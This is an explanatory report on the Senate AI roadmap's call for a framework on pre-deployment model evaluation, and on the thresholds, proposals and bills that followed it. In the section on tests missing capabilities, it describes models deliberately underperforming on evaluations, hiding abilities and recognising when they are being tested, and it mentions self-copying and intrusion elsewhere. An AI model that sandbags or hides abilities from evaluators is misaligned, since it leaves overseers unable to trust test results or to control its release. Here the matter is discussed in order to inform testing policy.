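# The 2024 Senate AI roadmap and its call for a framework on pre-deployment model evaluation

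## What did the Senate roadmap ask for on testing AI models before release?

On 15 May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published "Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence", a 31-page roadmap of recommendations on how the Senate should legislate on AI. Chuck Schumer (Democrat, New York), who was then the Senate majority leader, wrote it with Mike Rounds (Republican, South Dakota), Martin Heinrich (Democrat, New Mexico) and Todd Young (Republican, Indiana). Most of it deals with research money, jobs, elections, privacy, copyright and defense. One sentence, on page 17, deals with pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing an AI model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before its developer releases it or puts it to use. In that sentence the senators asked Senate committees to work out when the law should require such tests.

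At the time, no federal law required developers to test general-purpose models before release. The leading companies did run tests, but they chose the terms themselves.

### How four senators came to write it

Most Senate legislation is drafted by the committee with authority over its subject, called the committee of jurisdiction. AI falls under no single committee, and the four senators gave this as their reason for forming a group alongside the committee system. In the summer of 2023 they held three briefings for their colleagues, ending with the first classified briefing for all senators on AI alone. In the fall they held nine AI Insight Forums, closed to the public, where senators moderated and more than 150 outside experts spoke. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg attended the opening session, as did the heads of the AFL-CIO, the Writers Guild and the Leadership Conference on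 Civil and Human Rights.

Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Release Of The Roadmap* that over 70 senators attended at least one forum. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) reports that some senators, including Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, questioned whether the sessions were open and inclusive enough.

The roadmap is advice from four senators to their colleagues. It has no legal force, and no committee had to act on it. Schumer told the Senate that committee chairs should use it as a foundation for bills, which he hoped would pass by the end of the year. "It's the committees that do the legislating," he said. Richards (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, put the number of recommendations at over 80.

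### One sentence on page 17

The senators encourage "the relevant committees" to develop an "analytical framework" that specifies "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre ...". This is one item in a list of requests to committees in the chapter titled "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

The roadmap calls for a way to decide which circumstances would warrant requiring evaluation before release. A committee could do everything in that sentence of the roadmap and conclude that no circumstances warrant a requirement. The sentence specifies no committee, deadline, evaluator or penalty. It also doesn't qualify the term "AI models". Read literally, it covers a hospital's scheduling software as much as a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time.

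Readers differed on how much the senators had asked for. *All-In on AI*, a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, described the request as one for an "analytical and legislative framework", though the senators had not mentioned legislation in that sentence. Frazier described it more mildly, as encouraging committees to "explore" frameworks. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) covered the recommendations at length on the day of release but omitted this one.

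The rest of the chapter adds some of the detail missing from the clause. The senators first encourage companies to test in detail and "not to release AI systems that cannot meet industry standards", without specifying whose standards. They also ask committees to support the "development and standardization of risk testing and evaluation methodologies", so much of what companies were supposed to meet did not exist yet.

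Experts at the forums had proposed sorting AI systems by risk based on how people use them or on technical specifications, such as the amount of computation or the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The senators instead steered committees toward sorting systems by their capabilities, meaning what they can do. They wanted a regime that protects proprietary information, leaves room for innovation and allows regular updates as research advances.

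Capabilities are hard to measure, so the senators asked committees to explore "proxy metrics that may be used in the interim" where tests fall short. A proxy metric is an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. The best known is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model.

That fallback is important to the evaluation clause. If Congress required tests for every model with dangerous capabilities, nobody could tell which models the law covered without testing them first. An easier check has to identify which models to test, and the capability test can then determine what happens next.

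Elsewhere in the roadmap, the senators suggested that committees might, if necessary, place "case-by-case requirements", including testing, on high-risk uses of AI. They used their firmest language about the government's own purchases, where they believed the government "must ensure appropriate testing and evaluation".

Two requests in the national security chapter take much the same form as the evaluation clause. One is for a framework on "when, or if, export controls should be placed on powerful AI systems". The other is for a framework on when a system would pose so grave a risk in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it. The senators offered a precedent for classification, the Energy Department's treatment of Restricted Data (the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets), but none for testing. Both national security requests cover only powerful systems, while the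 evaluation clause has no such limit.

### What the experts had told the senators

The chapter on risks shares its title with the eighth forum, held on 6 December 2023. Bourgon (2023) notes in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* that the forum had a more dramatic name on the day, "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Seventeen experts took part, and fifteen of them appear in the U.S. Senate's *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The first hour was on risks and the second on solutions. Schumer (2023) says in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* that the aim was to consider "what guardrails, if any" the country needed.

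In the roadmap's appendix, the senators reported that forum participants "varied substantially in their level of concern" about catastrophic risk. Participants agreed that more research was needed, including standard baselines for risk assessment. Several wanted to keep the focus on harms already happening. The summary contains nothing on whether the law should require tests before release. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) listed four points on which he said everyone could agree. None was about requiring such tests, although one was the need for enforced guardrails against "a race to the bottom by unscrupulous companies". Only the summary of the fourth forum, on high-impact uses such as lending and health care, mentions testing before deployment. Some participants there wanted tests to catch effects on civil rights and public safety.

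The senators therefore had little agreement on testing to include in the roadmap, which they described as a list of areas of consensus. Written statements from the eighth forum show some of the disagreement. Bourgon, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group focused on the dangers of advanced AI, argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable systems. Omaar's *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* urged policymakers to stay clear-eyed about "grandiose, uncertain claims".

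### The four decisions inside the request

Any committee that took up the request would have to decide which models need testing, who should test them and when, and what should happen after a bad result.

Training compute is an attractive trigger for required testing because a developer can estimate it before training starts and a model's ability tends to rise with it. Kaplan (2023), in *Written Statement for AI Insight Forum*, described how he and fellow founders of Anthropic had found that models grew predictably smarter as they got larger and trained on more data. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, recommended compute as a stopgap because regulators often cannot know an advanced system's properties before it exists, but can be reasonably confident that systems with little training compute need less control.

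Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, thought this was a mistake. He conceded that a 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but said either can power a drone or a laboratory that makes bioweapons. He thought it made sense to regulate weapons and medical devices, but not motors. Likewise, he wanted rules for applications of AI, with stricter rules for those that are dangerous or have large audiences.

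Ng's analogy is weak in one respect, because a motor's horsepower doesn't indicate what the motor will be used for, while extra training compute tends to make a model better at many tasks at once, some of them dangerous. Reach is also a poor trigger for testing before release, since an unreleased model has no users to count. But Ng was right that a compute threshold can miss risky models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also says that some models below the threshold for the most advanced systems may still pose systemic risks through reach, scalability or scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps).

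A compute threshold also becomes outdated. Kaplan thought training methods were improving exponentially, and faster than Moore's Law, the rule of thumb for progress in computer chips. As methods improve, developers need less computation to reach the same ability, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Bengio accepted this and wanted the threshold to change over time.

Model size is another possible trigger. Parameters are easy to count, but the count doesn't reflect how much data the developer used to train the model. Legislators can also combine triggers, as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did in defining a "dual-use foundation model". Under that definition, reproduced by the Washington think tank CNAS (2023), a model must have at least tens of billions of parameters and must also perform very well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that seriously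 threaten security or public health. Measured ability on its own is closest to what the senators preferred. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised that preference in comments to Frazier, at least for biological risks, because it would not interfere with most innovation.

The senators did not choose whether the developer, an outside evaluator or a government body should run the tests. The developer knows the model best but has the most to gain from a pass. An outside evaluator, such as a private auditing firm, has less at stake but needs access to the model and a standard to apply. A government body can draw on classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks, if it can hire qualified staff. The senators did ask for money for the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a testing body that the Biden administration created in the Commerce Department in 2023. Its successor,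 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now evaluates frontier models before release, according to Aruba Today's *U.S. to assess new AI models before their release*.

Bengio also argued that developers should have to prove safety, as drug companies do, so that the government does not have to hunt for a safety problem in each model. He thought this would give developers a reason to fund safety research. Russell (2023), in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, took the same position, and cited nuclear power and aviation as well as medicines. He admitted that "safe" was too vague to test against, and proposed starting with a few plainly unacceptable behaviors: a system copying itself or breaking into other computers, divulging classified information, and defaming real people.

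The term "pre-deployment" leaves the timing of a test unclear, because a company may use a model internally for months before the public sees it. Russell wanted proof of safety before release. Bengio wanted it earlier, "prior to full training and deployment". Ng considered a model under test in a company's data center to be only technology, and thought the rules should begin when someone builds a product with it. An early test covers dangers that do not depend on customers, such as theft of the model or a loss of control inside the company, but its results may not hold for the finished system. Timing matters most for open models, which anyone can download and run. Bengio pointed out that once a developer has published one, nobody can know where all the copies are. A test before publication is therefore the last one that can prevent harm. The senators touched on open models in the item just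 above the evaluation clause, where they asked committees to study the differences between closed and open-source release.

The mildest rule would require the developer to disclose a bad test result to the government or the public. A stronger rule would require the developer to fix the problem or add safeguards. The strongest would block release. If no model may come out until a public authority approves it, the system amounts to licensing. Bengio proposed licensing for very powerful systems, plus an off-switch that the regulator could trigger. Russell wanted regulators to remove a model from the market if it crossed one of his red lines, possibly with fines. The senators proposed much less than this. As Davis Wright Tremaine observed, they called for neither a general licensing regime nor a new agency.

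### The rules in force in May 2024

The committees could build on Executive Order 14110. Biden signed it on 30 October 2023, and it stayed in effect until 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The order required developers to report to the government on models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Bengio called this an important first step, but noted that it did not impose controls.

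The order's provisions on cloud computing, in the Federal Register (2023), use the same number as an explicit placeholder. The Commerce Department was to determine which technical conditions give a model the potential to help with malicious hacking. Until it did, a model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster in a single data center with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. (At full theoretical speed, a cluster of exactly that capacity would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the threshold.) The order had therefore already adopted the roadmap's interim proxy six months before the roadmap was published.

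Biden had also asked the Department of Homeland Security a narrower version of the senators' question. By late April 2024, the department was to study whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, consulting outside model evaluators where appropriate. Its report to the president was to include recommendations on "requirements for safety evaluations".

Companies had also made voluntary commitments. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, sorts models into safety levels loosely modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and requires stricter safeguards as a model's potential for catastrophe grows. Kaplan told the senators that the policy implicitly required Anthropic to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. *Statement of Aleksander Mądry* (Mądry, 2023)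 describes a similar document that OpenAI was drafting, with tests for persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons and autonomy, and thresholds that would trigger changes in how the company developed and released models. In both cases, the developer would test its own models and act on their measured abilities. Neither commitment was backed by statute, and each company could change its policy at any time.

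The European Union had gone furthest toward a binding rule. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, and the law presumes that it has them once its training compute passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the Commission can also designate models on other grounds, and it must amend the threshold when technical progress makes that necessary. The other grounds listed in *CHAPTER V*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act, include the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. The developer of such a model must evaluate it with standardized methods, attack it to find weaknesses, and reduce the risks it finds. These duties, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, began to apply only on 2 August 2025, more than a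 year after the roadmap came out.

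## How was the request received, and how did critics propose to fill it in?

The roadmap drew praise and anger when it came out in May 2024, but little of either concerned its clause on evaluating models before release. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that most of the discussion was about money, because the senators wanted the government to spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defense. It also listed the evaluation clause among the other passages that stood out.

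### Reactions to the roadmap as a whole

Industry liked the roadmap. Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, collected about twenty statements and quoted IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, who said the company would "help bring this roadmap to life". Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was glad to find no "AI scaremongering" and no call for a single federal agency to regulate all AI. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, thought the senators had learned from Europe, which in her view had regulated strictly and neglected innovation. She added that Congress could address many worries about AI with guidelines and incentives. On that view, a committee would have to show that voluntary testing falls short before making it compulsory.

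Some groups that wanted new AI laws were also pleased. Gastfriend (2024), in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Applauds Release of Senate AI Roadmap*, praised the roadmap's breadth and urged Congress to follow it with legislation and to fund the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the U.S. AI Safety Institute. That funding matters for the evaluation clause because a duty to test is of little use without good tests.

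Civil rights and consumer groups were mostly scathing. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Biden administration's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said a year of closed meetings had produced a document without corporate accountability or protection for basic rights. She also called it "too flimsy to protect our values", as Lazzaro reports in *Senate AI group punts on regulation*. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) said the senators had barely acknowledged well-documented harms, such as tenant-screening software that attributes eviction records to the wrong people because their names are similar.

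The harshest criticism came from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. Its directors, Kak and Myers West, said that the nine forums "functioned as a stalling tactic" and had diverted momentum for regulation into a process that industry dominated. The privacy group EPIC (2024) reports that it joined 52 other organizations and advocates in releasing a shadow report on 20 May. The report, *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Friends of the Earth, 2024), includes a timeline of Schumer's calls for urgency beside a list of what regulators elsewhere did in the same months. Schumer said in May 2023 that there was no time for delay, but a year later he had brought no AI bill to the Senate floor.

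The timeline is good evidence of delay, but it doesn't prove that anyone intended it. Schumer's explanation, which Lazzaro quotes from the New York Times, was that AI was changing too quickly and the group "didn't want to rush this". Lazzaro made one criticism that doesn't depend on motive, which is that the four senators formed their group because AI fit no single committee, then handed the work back to the committees after a year.

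Several of these critics did want mandatory testing, though they didn't mention the clause. Kak and Myers West called for rules that make companies show that products are safe before releasing them. In the statements Miller and Hendrix collected, Damon Hewitt of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law promoted the group's model bill, which would require tests for bias and other harms before and after deployment. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology wanted testing requirements that provide "genuine accountability". Venzke wanted audits, and wanted operators to retire any system whose harms they could not fix.

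Most of these groups had a different kind of test in mind from the ones Bengio and Russell had described to the senators. To test for bias, an evaluator checks how a tool treats people in a particular use, such as hiring or lending, so the natural trigger for requiring the test is that use. A hiring tool may take little computation to train, so a compute threshold would miss it however much harm it did. The clause is broad enough to cover both kinds of test, but the senators preferred to sort systems by capabilities, which favored the people worried about powerful general-purpose models.

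### The few who discussed the clause

*Senate's AI Roadmap Released* (2024), in the libertarian magazine Reason, welcomed the clause only as a better option than the European Union's AI Act, which it described as making government officials evaluate new AI products for safety before public release. In its view, the roadmap "more sensibly" asked when a requirement would be warranted. This view reflected a general preference for permissionless innovation, in which developers are free to release products without prior approval, particularly while AI was at such an early stage.

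The contrast with Europe is overdrawn, because the AI Act makes developers of the most advanced general-purpose models do the evaluation themselves. Reason's support was conditional, because a committee could study the question and decide that a government test was warranted. The magazine admitted that it could not guarantee what Congress would do later.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Senate AI Working Group's Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered* also approved of the roadmap's omissions, citing analyst Adam Thierer's observation that the senators largely avoided mandatory licensing and auditing.

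Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and worries about its catastrophic risks, reviewed the document passage by passage in *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*. He thought the chapter on risks was heading in the right direction and its questions were good, but on the answers, he wrote, "They punt." He especially liked its focus on a model's capabilities rather than its uses, because a developer's stated plans for a model reveal little about what other people could do with it.

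He noted that the clause didn't say who would evaluate the models. He presumed that a good framework would specify when to use the developer (as in SB 1047, a California bill then under debate), an outside group such as the nonprofit METR, or the government. He also objected that the senators treated release as the dangerous moment. He wrote that this view was accurate enough in 2024 but might not remain so as models improved.

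Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, raised a more basic objection. He liked much of the roadmap but complained that several provisions were designed for "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". In his statement to Miller and Hendrix, he cited export controls on AI and the idea of classifying powerful systems like nuclear secrets. He did not mention testing, but his objection applies there too, since a costly testing requirement is hard to justify if the dangers are imaginary.

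Another free-market critic had the opposite impression. Londoño (2024), in *The Good, The Bad, and the Unanswered in Sen. Schumer's AI Roadmap*, praised the senators for moving away from talk of existential risk. Mowshowitz explained how readers could disagree about this. The roadmap uses the words "existential" and "catastrophic" only once each, both in the appendix, but its main text includes many of the policies that people worried about such risks wanted. He thought ordinary concerns were enough to justify those policies. For testing, at least, neither side needs to rely on arguments about existential risk. If critics object that there is little evidence of danger, tests are one of the main ways to get some.

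### The Future of Life Institute's answer

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit best known for its 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on the largest AI training runs, made the most complete attempt to fill in the request. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, FLI's president, Tegmark (2024), called the roadmap "a good step in the right direction" and asked for faster action. A month later, on 17 June, the Future of Life Institute's *Turning Vision into Action* (2024) set out what that action should be.

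FLI worried mainly about delay. It complained that in most cases the senators had asked committees to consider frameworks on which legislation could later be based. Under the evaluation clause, for example, a committee would first have to write the framework, and Congress would then have to pass a bill based on it. FLI pointed out that the November election might change both the Senate's priorities and its members. It also thought that regulating a technology late is harder, as with social media, because by then much of the economy depends on it.

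The Center for AI Policy had made a similar complaint in *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), a day after the roadmap's release, and offered its own model bill. The bill would create a government office authorized to collect information about dangerous capabilities and prepare to intervene.

Reason and FLI disagreed mainly about whether it would be worse for Congress to regulate too early or too late. Early regulation may burden useful products to prevent harms that never occur, while waiting may allow developers to release a dangerous model before any rule exists to stop them.

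FLI proposed a system for the most advanced general-purpose models, alongside ordinary rules for specialized tools. A model used in schools, hospitals, banks and the military doesn't fall clearly under any one agency, so FLI wanted a central federal authority, which could start inside the Commerce or Energy Department. Developers would need a license to distribute a model, and monitoring would continue after release. FLI wanted thorough testing in secure environments for models whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) are open to the public.

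Independent auditors with no financial stake in the outcome would do the testing. The government would employ or accredit them, and they could block a release if they found a significant unresolved risk. FLI would let developers do some assessments of weaker systems themselves, but never the safety checks on the riskiest ones.

In the shadow report, Friends of the Earth and its coalition warned that even formally independent auditors can come to depend on a good reputation with industry and soften their judgments. Accreditation would help only if the government was willing to withdraw it from lenient auditors.

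FLI put the burden of proof on the developer, as Bengio and Russell had, but it went further and would have required the developer to show that the system was safe and secure and also had a "net public benefit". That last condition seems a mistake. An auditor can check whether a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen, but no test before release can establish that a general-purpose model will do more good than harm once millions of people use it. The decision would therefore rest largely on the regulator's judgment, and people who oppose licensing fear this kind of discretion.

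### Four triggers, and three models to try them on

FLI wanted to require an audit and a license for any model that was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, had more than 100 billion parameters, was trained on more than 2 trillion tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes), or passed a set score on a benchmark of capability or risk. FLI gave these numbers as examples of roughly the right level.

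FLI did not rely on a single compute threshold because better training methods might produce dangerous models below it, and developers might design their models to stay just under it. FLI chose 10^25 to match the European Union, instead of the 10^26 in Biden's executive order. It estimated that the lower threshold would cover fewer than ten existing systems.

A standard approximation for training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Suppose a developer trains three models, with 8, 70 and 400 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens each.

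| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Over 2 trillion tokens | Over 100 billion parameters | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

FLI's list covers all three models, two of them only because of the token trigger. The smallest uses about a fourteenth of the compute threshold but would still need an independent audit and a license. Even a model with 1 billion parameters trained on slightly more than 2 trillion tokens would qualify, though its training compute would be around 1.2 × 10^22, less than 1/800 of the 10^25 threshold.

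The compute trigger adds almost nothing to the list. Training a model just within both the parameter and token limits takes at most about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so a developer would have to go through the same data more than eight times to reach 10^25 without exceeding either limit. FLI's estimate of fewer than ten systems therefore applies to the compute trigger alone, and the full list would have covered more models. The token trigger would also have worked against FLI's aim of sparing smaller developers who can't afford to train the most powerful systems.

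The executive order's threshold has the opposite problem because it excludes all three models. Even the largest was trained with only a little over a third of the required 10^26 operations. The European threshold covers the largest model but not the 70-billion-parameter one. If better training methods later gave a model of that smaller size the abilities of the largest, a compute rule would still exclude it.

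FLI's benchmark trigger could catch such a model because it is the only one of the four based on what a model can do, which also makes it the best match for the senators' preference for capabilities. But someone has to run the benchmark first, and FLI conceded that no established benchmark could measure a model's capacity for hazardous behavior without extensive testing, so the trigger was the least ready of the four to use in 2024.

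Including too many models does little damage if they face only a short screening test, but FLI's proposal would place heavy burdens on an 8-billion-parameter model that qualified. FLI wanted models above its threshold to be audited and licensed. For the most advanced systems, which it defined by roughly the same thresholds, it also wanted strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care.

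FLI's own principle of lighter rules for weaker systems suggests a better arrangement, in which the numerical triggers lead only to a screening test and a full audit follows only if the results are worrying. Dropping the token trigger would also have helped here. Only the largest of the three models would then have needed a license, unless one of the others scored highly on the benchmark.

### Tests can miss what a model can do

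All of this assumes that the tests work. Mowshowitz thought overconfidence in them was the most obvious way the senators' approach could go badly wrong. Tests can overstate a model's capabilities, for example if its developer trains it on the questions, but evaluators can mostly prevent that by keeping the questions private or changing them often. He was much more worried about tests that understate a model's capabilities, and listed well over a dozen ways this could happen.

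Many of the ways an evaluation can miss a model's abilities are ordinary failures of effort. A model may fail a task because the evaluator wrote a poor prompt, left out useful context or didn't get around its safeguards. The same model may succeed after a little extra training, with better software around it, or with help from a user who knows the subject. Evaluators may also test the wrong abilities, or fail to recognize a correct answer because they don't understand it.

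Tests can also fail because the developer or the model conceals an ability. A developer could remove the narrow skill that a test measures and leave the broader ability intact, or train the model to hide what it can do. The model might also recognize the test and underperform without being trained to. Finally, a test just before release comes too late if the model has already done something dangerous during training.

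Researchers have found that advanced models can often tell when someone is evaluating them. This makes good behavior in a test weaker evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere, though it doesn't show that the models hide dangerous abilities.

This is a problem for every version of compulsory testing, especially licensing, because a licensing authority may officially approve a model if a test misses a dangerous ability. Putting the burden of proof on the developer, as FLI proposed, doesn't solve the problem, because the developer would try to prove safety with much the same tests.

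Mowshowitz still wanted evaluations. He advised running many different tests and giving different testers the resources to look for anything. For a model large enough to break new ground, he would not rely on a good result alone. The senators had suggested proxy metrics for cases where tests fall short, and he agreed that regulators should use the best proxy available until they have something better.

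Training compute is useful here because it doesn't depend on how the model behaves. A model that underperforms on a test can't change how many operations its developer used to train it. If a model took far more compute than its predecessors but scores no better on dangerous tasks, evaluators have a reason to test it more thoroughly. The concern about innovation that Melissa Hopkins raised with Frazier is weaker if high training compute leads only to more testing.

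Even combining the two checks would miss a model that takes little compute to train and hides its abilities. Mowshowitz thought that nobody yet knew how to proceed safely beyond a certain level of capability, whatever mix of methods they used.

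## What did the Senate do with the request in 2024 and 2025?

No Senate committee is known to have issued a report, held a hearing or written a bill in 2024 or 2025 that it presented as the framework the four senators had requested. Staff may have worked on the question without publishing anything, and senators may have raised it at a hearing on another subject. Three bills proposed something similar. One would have set up voluntary testing, and two would have required developers to take part in some kind of evaluation before release. None reached a vote in the full Senate.

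### Voluntary tests at the AI Safety Institute

Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (S. 4178) on 18 April 2024, a month before the roadmap. Todd Young, who co-wrote the roadmap, was her main Republican cosponsor. The bill would have written the AI Safety Institute into law, so that a later president could not abolish it without Congress.

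Under the bill as introduced, the institute would have helped companies and agencies develop "voluntary best practices" for assessing AI systems. Its evaluations of AI's effects would have relied on "publicly available and voluntarily provided information", so companies could have declined to provide it. These provisions address the roadmap's request for standard testing methods more than its evaluation clause, because they don't say when testing should be compulsory. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the roadmap endorsed only Section 202 of the bill, which is about prize competitions for AI research.

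The Commerce Committee approved the bill along with nine others on AI just before the August recess. The law firm Mintz, in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances 10 AI Bills* (2024), still described the institute's standards as voluntary and thought there was too little time left to pass any of the ten. Cantwell formally sent a rewritten version to the full Senate only on 18 December. The Lobby News' *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* records that she did so without a written report, so the committee left no account of its reasoning on testing there either. The bill died when the 118th Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

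### Romney's plan, from license to veto

Before they published the roadmap, the senators who wrote it received a detailed proposal for compulsory testing. On 16 April 2024 Mitt Romney (Republican, Utah), Jack Reed (Democrat, Rhode Island), Jerry Moran (Republican, Kansas) and Angus King (independent, Maine) sent them a letter with a short framework attached, which the Office of Senator Reed (2024) published. The framework covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or intended for work in bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

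Developers of these models would notify an overseer before training and obtain a license before release. The license evaluation would consider only safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. A low-risk model might get a license for open release, and a riskier one might be limited to vetted customers. Romney's group did not choose the overseer, but listed an interagency body, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department and a new agency as options.

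That settles most of what the evaluation clause still left open a month later.

On 19 December 2024 Romney's group, which now included Maggie Hassan (Democrat, New Hampshire), turned the framework into a bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). They kept the 10^26 threshold, added radiological threats to the list, and gave oversight to a new office in the Commerce Department. The office would design a test, and the developer would run it and send in the results. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Hassan's office, calls this a "take-home test". The under secretary in charge could then open a review of up to 90 days.

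The biggest change since April was that a developer would no longer need a license. Instead, the under secretary could prohibit a release after finding that the developer had done too little to reduce one of the listed risks. The sponsors called this a presumption of approval. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years, and breaking the act's other rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

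The bill bans the release of a model that the under secretary has prohibited, but it doesn't expressly require the developer to wait for a review to finish. Unless the department closed this gap by regulation, a developer could apparently submit its results and release the model the next day. If the model were open, prohibiting it three months later would be useless.

The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee two weeks before the Congress ended, too late for it to advance. Romney, who was retiring, said he hoped it would be a "starting point for discussion".

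### Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program

Josh Hawley (Republican, Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat, Connecticut) had also started with licensing, in a 2023 proposal mentioned in Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024). On 29 September 2025 they introduced a milder bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). It would require every developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a testing program at the Energy Department. Developers would have to give the department whatever it requested, which could include the system's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release such a system without complying, and the penalty would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation.

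A bad test result would have no automatic consequence. The department would give the developer a report on the risks and develop recommendations for containing them, but it couldn't stop a developer that had cooperated from going ahead with a release. Under Romney's bill, by contrast, a government office could have blocked a release but would have depended largely on tests the developer had run. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also leaves it unclear whether the department must finish testing before release. The program will "offer" testing and developers must "participate", but the bill doesn't define participation.

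In *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), the MIRI research group that Bourgon ran welcomed the bill but regretted that it required no disclosure before training or before a company uses a system internally. This may slightly understate the bill's reach. The bill counts anyone who takes steps to start a training run as a developer, so the department could arguably ask for information earlier. But the department would need to know about the system to ask, and the developer wouldn't have to announce the run.

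The bill would require the Energy Secretary to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent federal oversight within 360 days of enactment, with recommendations on standards, certification and licensing. This provision is closer to the roadmap's evaluation clause than anything else senators proposed in these two years. Unlike the roadmap, it names an official responsible for the framework, sets a deadline and provides for test results to base the framework on.

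The Senate referred this bill to the Commerce Committee too, and it got no further in 2025. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that its sponsors were still pressing for a vote a year later.

Both compulsory bills used the threshold from Biden's executive order, so neither would have covered even the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example.

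### What Congress passed instead

Congress passed AI provisions in the annual defense bill in December 2024. Mintz's *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions* (2024) describes them as the first of that Congress and says they mostly directed defense agencies to try out AI. Axios (2024) reported that the year-end spending bill left out the bills to regulate AI. A tracker by the law firm Steptoe (2025) lists one AI law enacted in 2025, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images published without consent.

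The defense bill of December 2025 came closer to addressing the request. According to Tech Policy Press, it required intelligence agencies to evaluate the AI models they use, including publicly available ones such as ChatGPT, for safety, efficacy and fairness. This fits the roadmap's firmest language on testing, which was about the government's own purchases. The duty falls on the agency that uses a model, so a developer with no intelligence agencies as customers can ignore it.

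### What the four authors did next

None of the senators who wrote the roadmap is known to have sponsored a bill in 2024 or 2025 that would require developers to test models before release. Most of their work on testing went into S. 4178, under which participation was voluntary. Young backed that bill from the start, and Schumer later became a cosponsor, but Heinrich did not.

Rounds added his name in the last weeks of 2024. He explained in NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation Before Trump Takes Office* that federal agencies couldn't each afford to hire their own AI experts, so it made sense to centralize the expertise at NIST. He also thought common standards would help the economy.

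Young and Cantwell reintroduced the bill on 26 February 2026. The new version has CAISI in place of the AI Safety Institute, and its standards are still voluntary, according to the Office of Senator Young's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). Two months later, Young, Heinrich and Rounds reintroduced the CREATE AI Act, which would give researchers shared access to data and software. The Office of Senator Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Advance AI Innovation, Reliability for Americans* (2026) says the act also aims to make AI safer and more reliable, though the act is a research program.

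### Why so little followed

The Senate was short of time in 2024. In June, Romney told Roll Call that his proposal was unlikely to pass that year "because we move as slow as molasses", particularly in an election year. The Commerce Committee had to reschedule its session on AI bills several times. After the election, Axios (2024) counted 24 legislative days left. Lack of time can't explain the outcome in 2025, though, when a new Congress had two years ahead of it.

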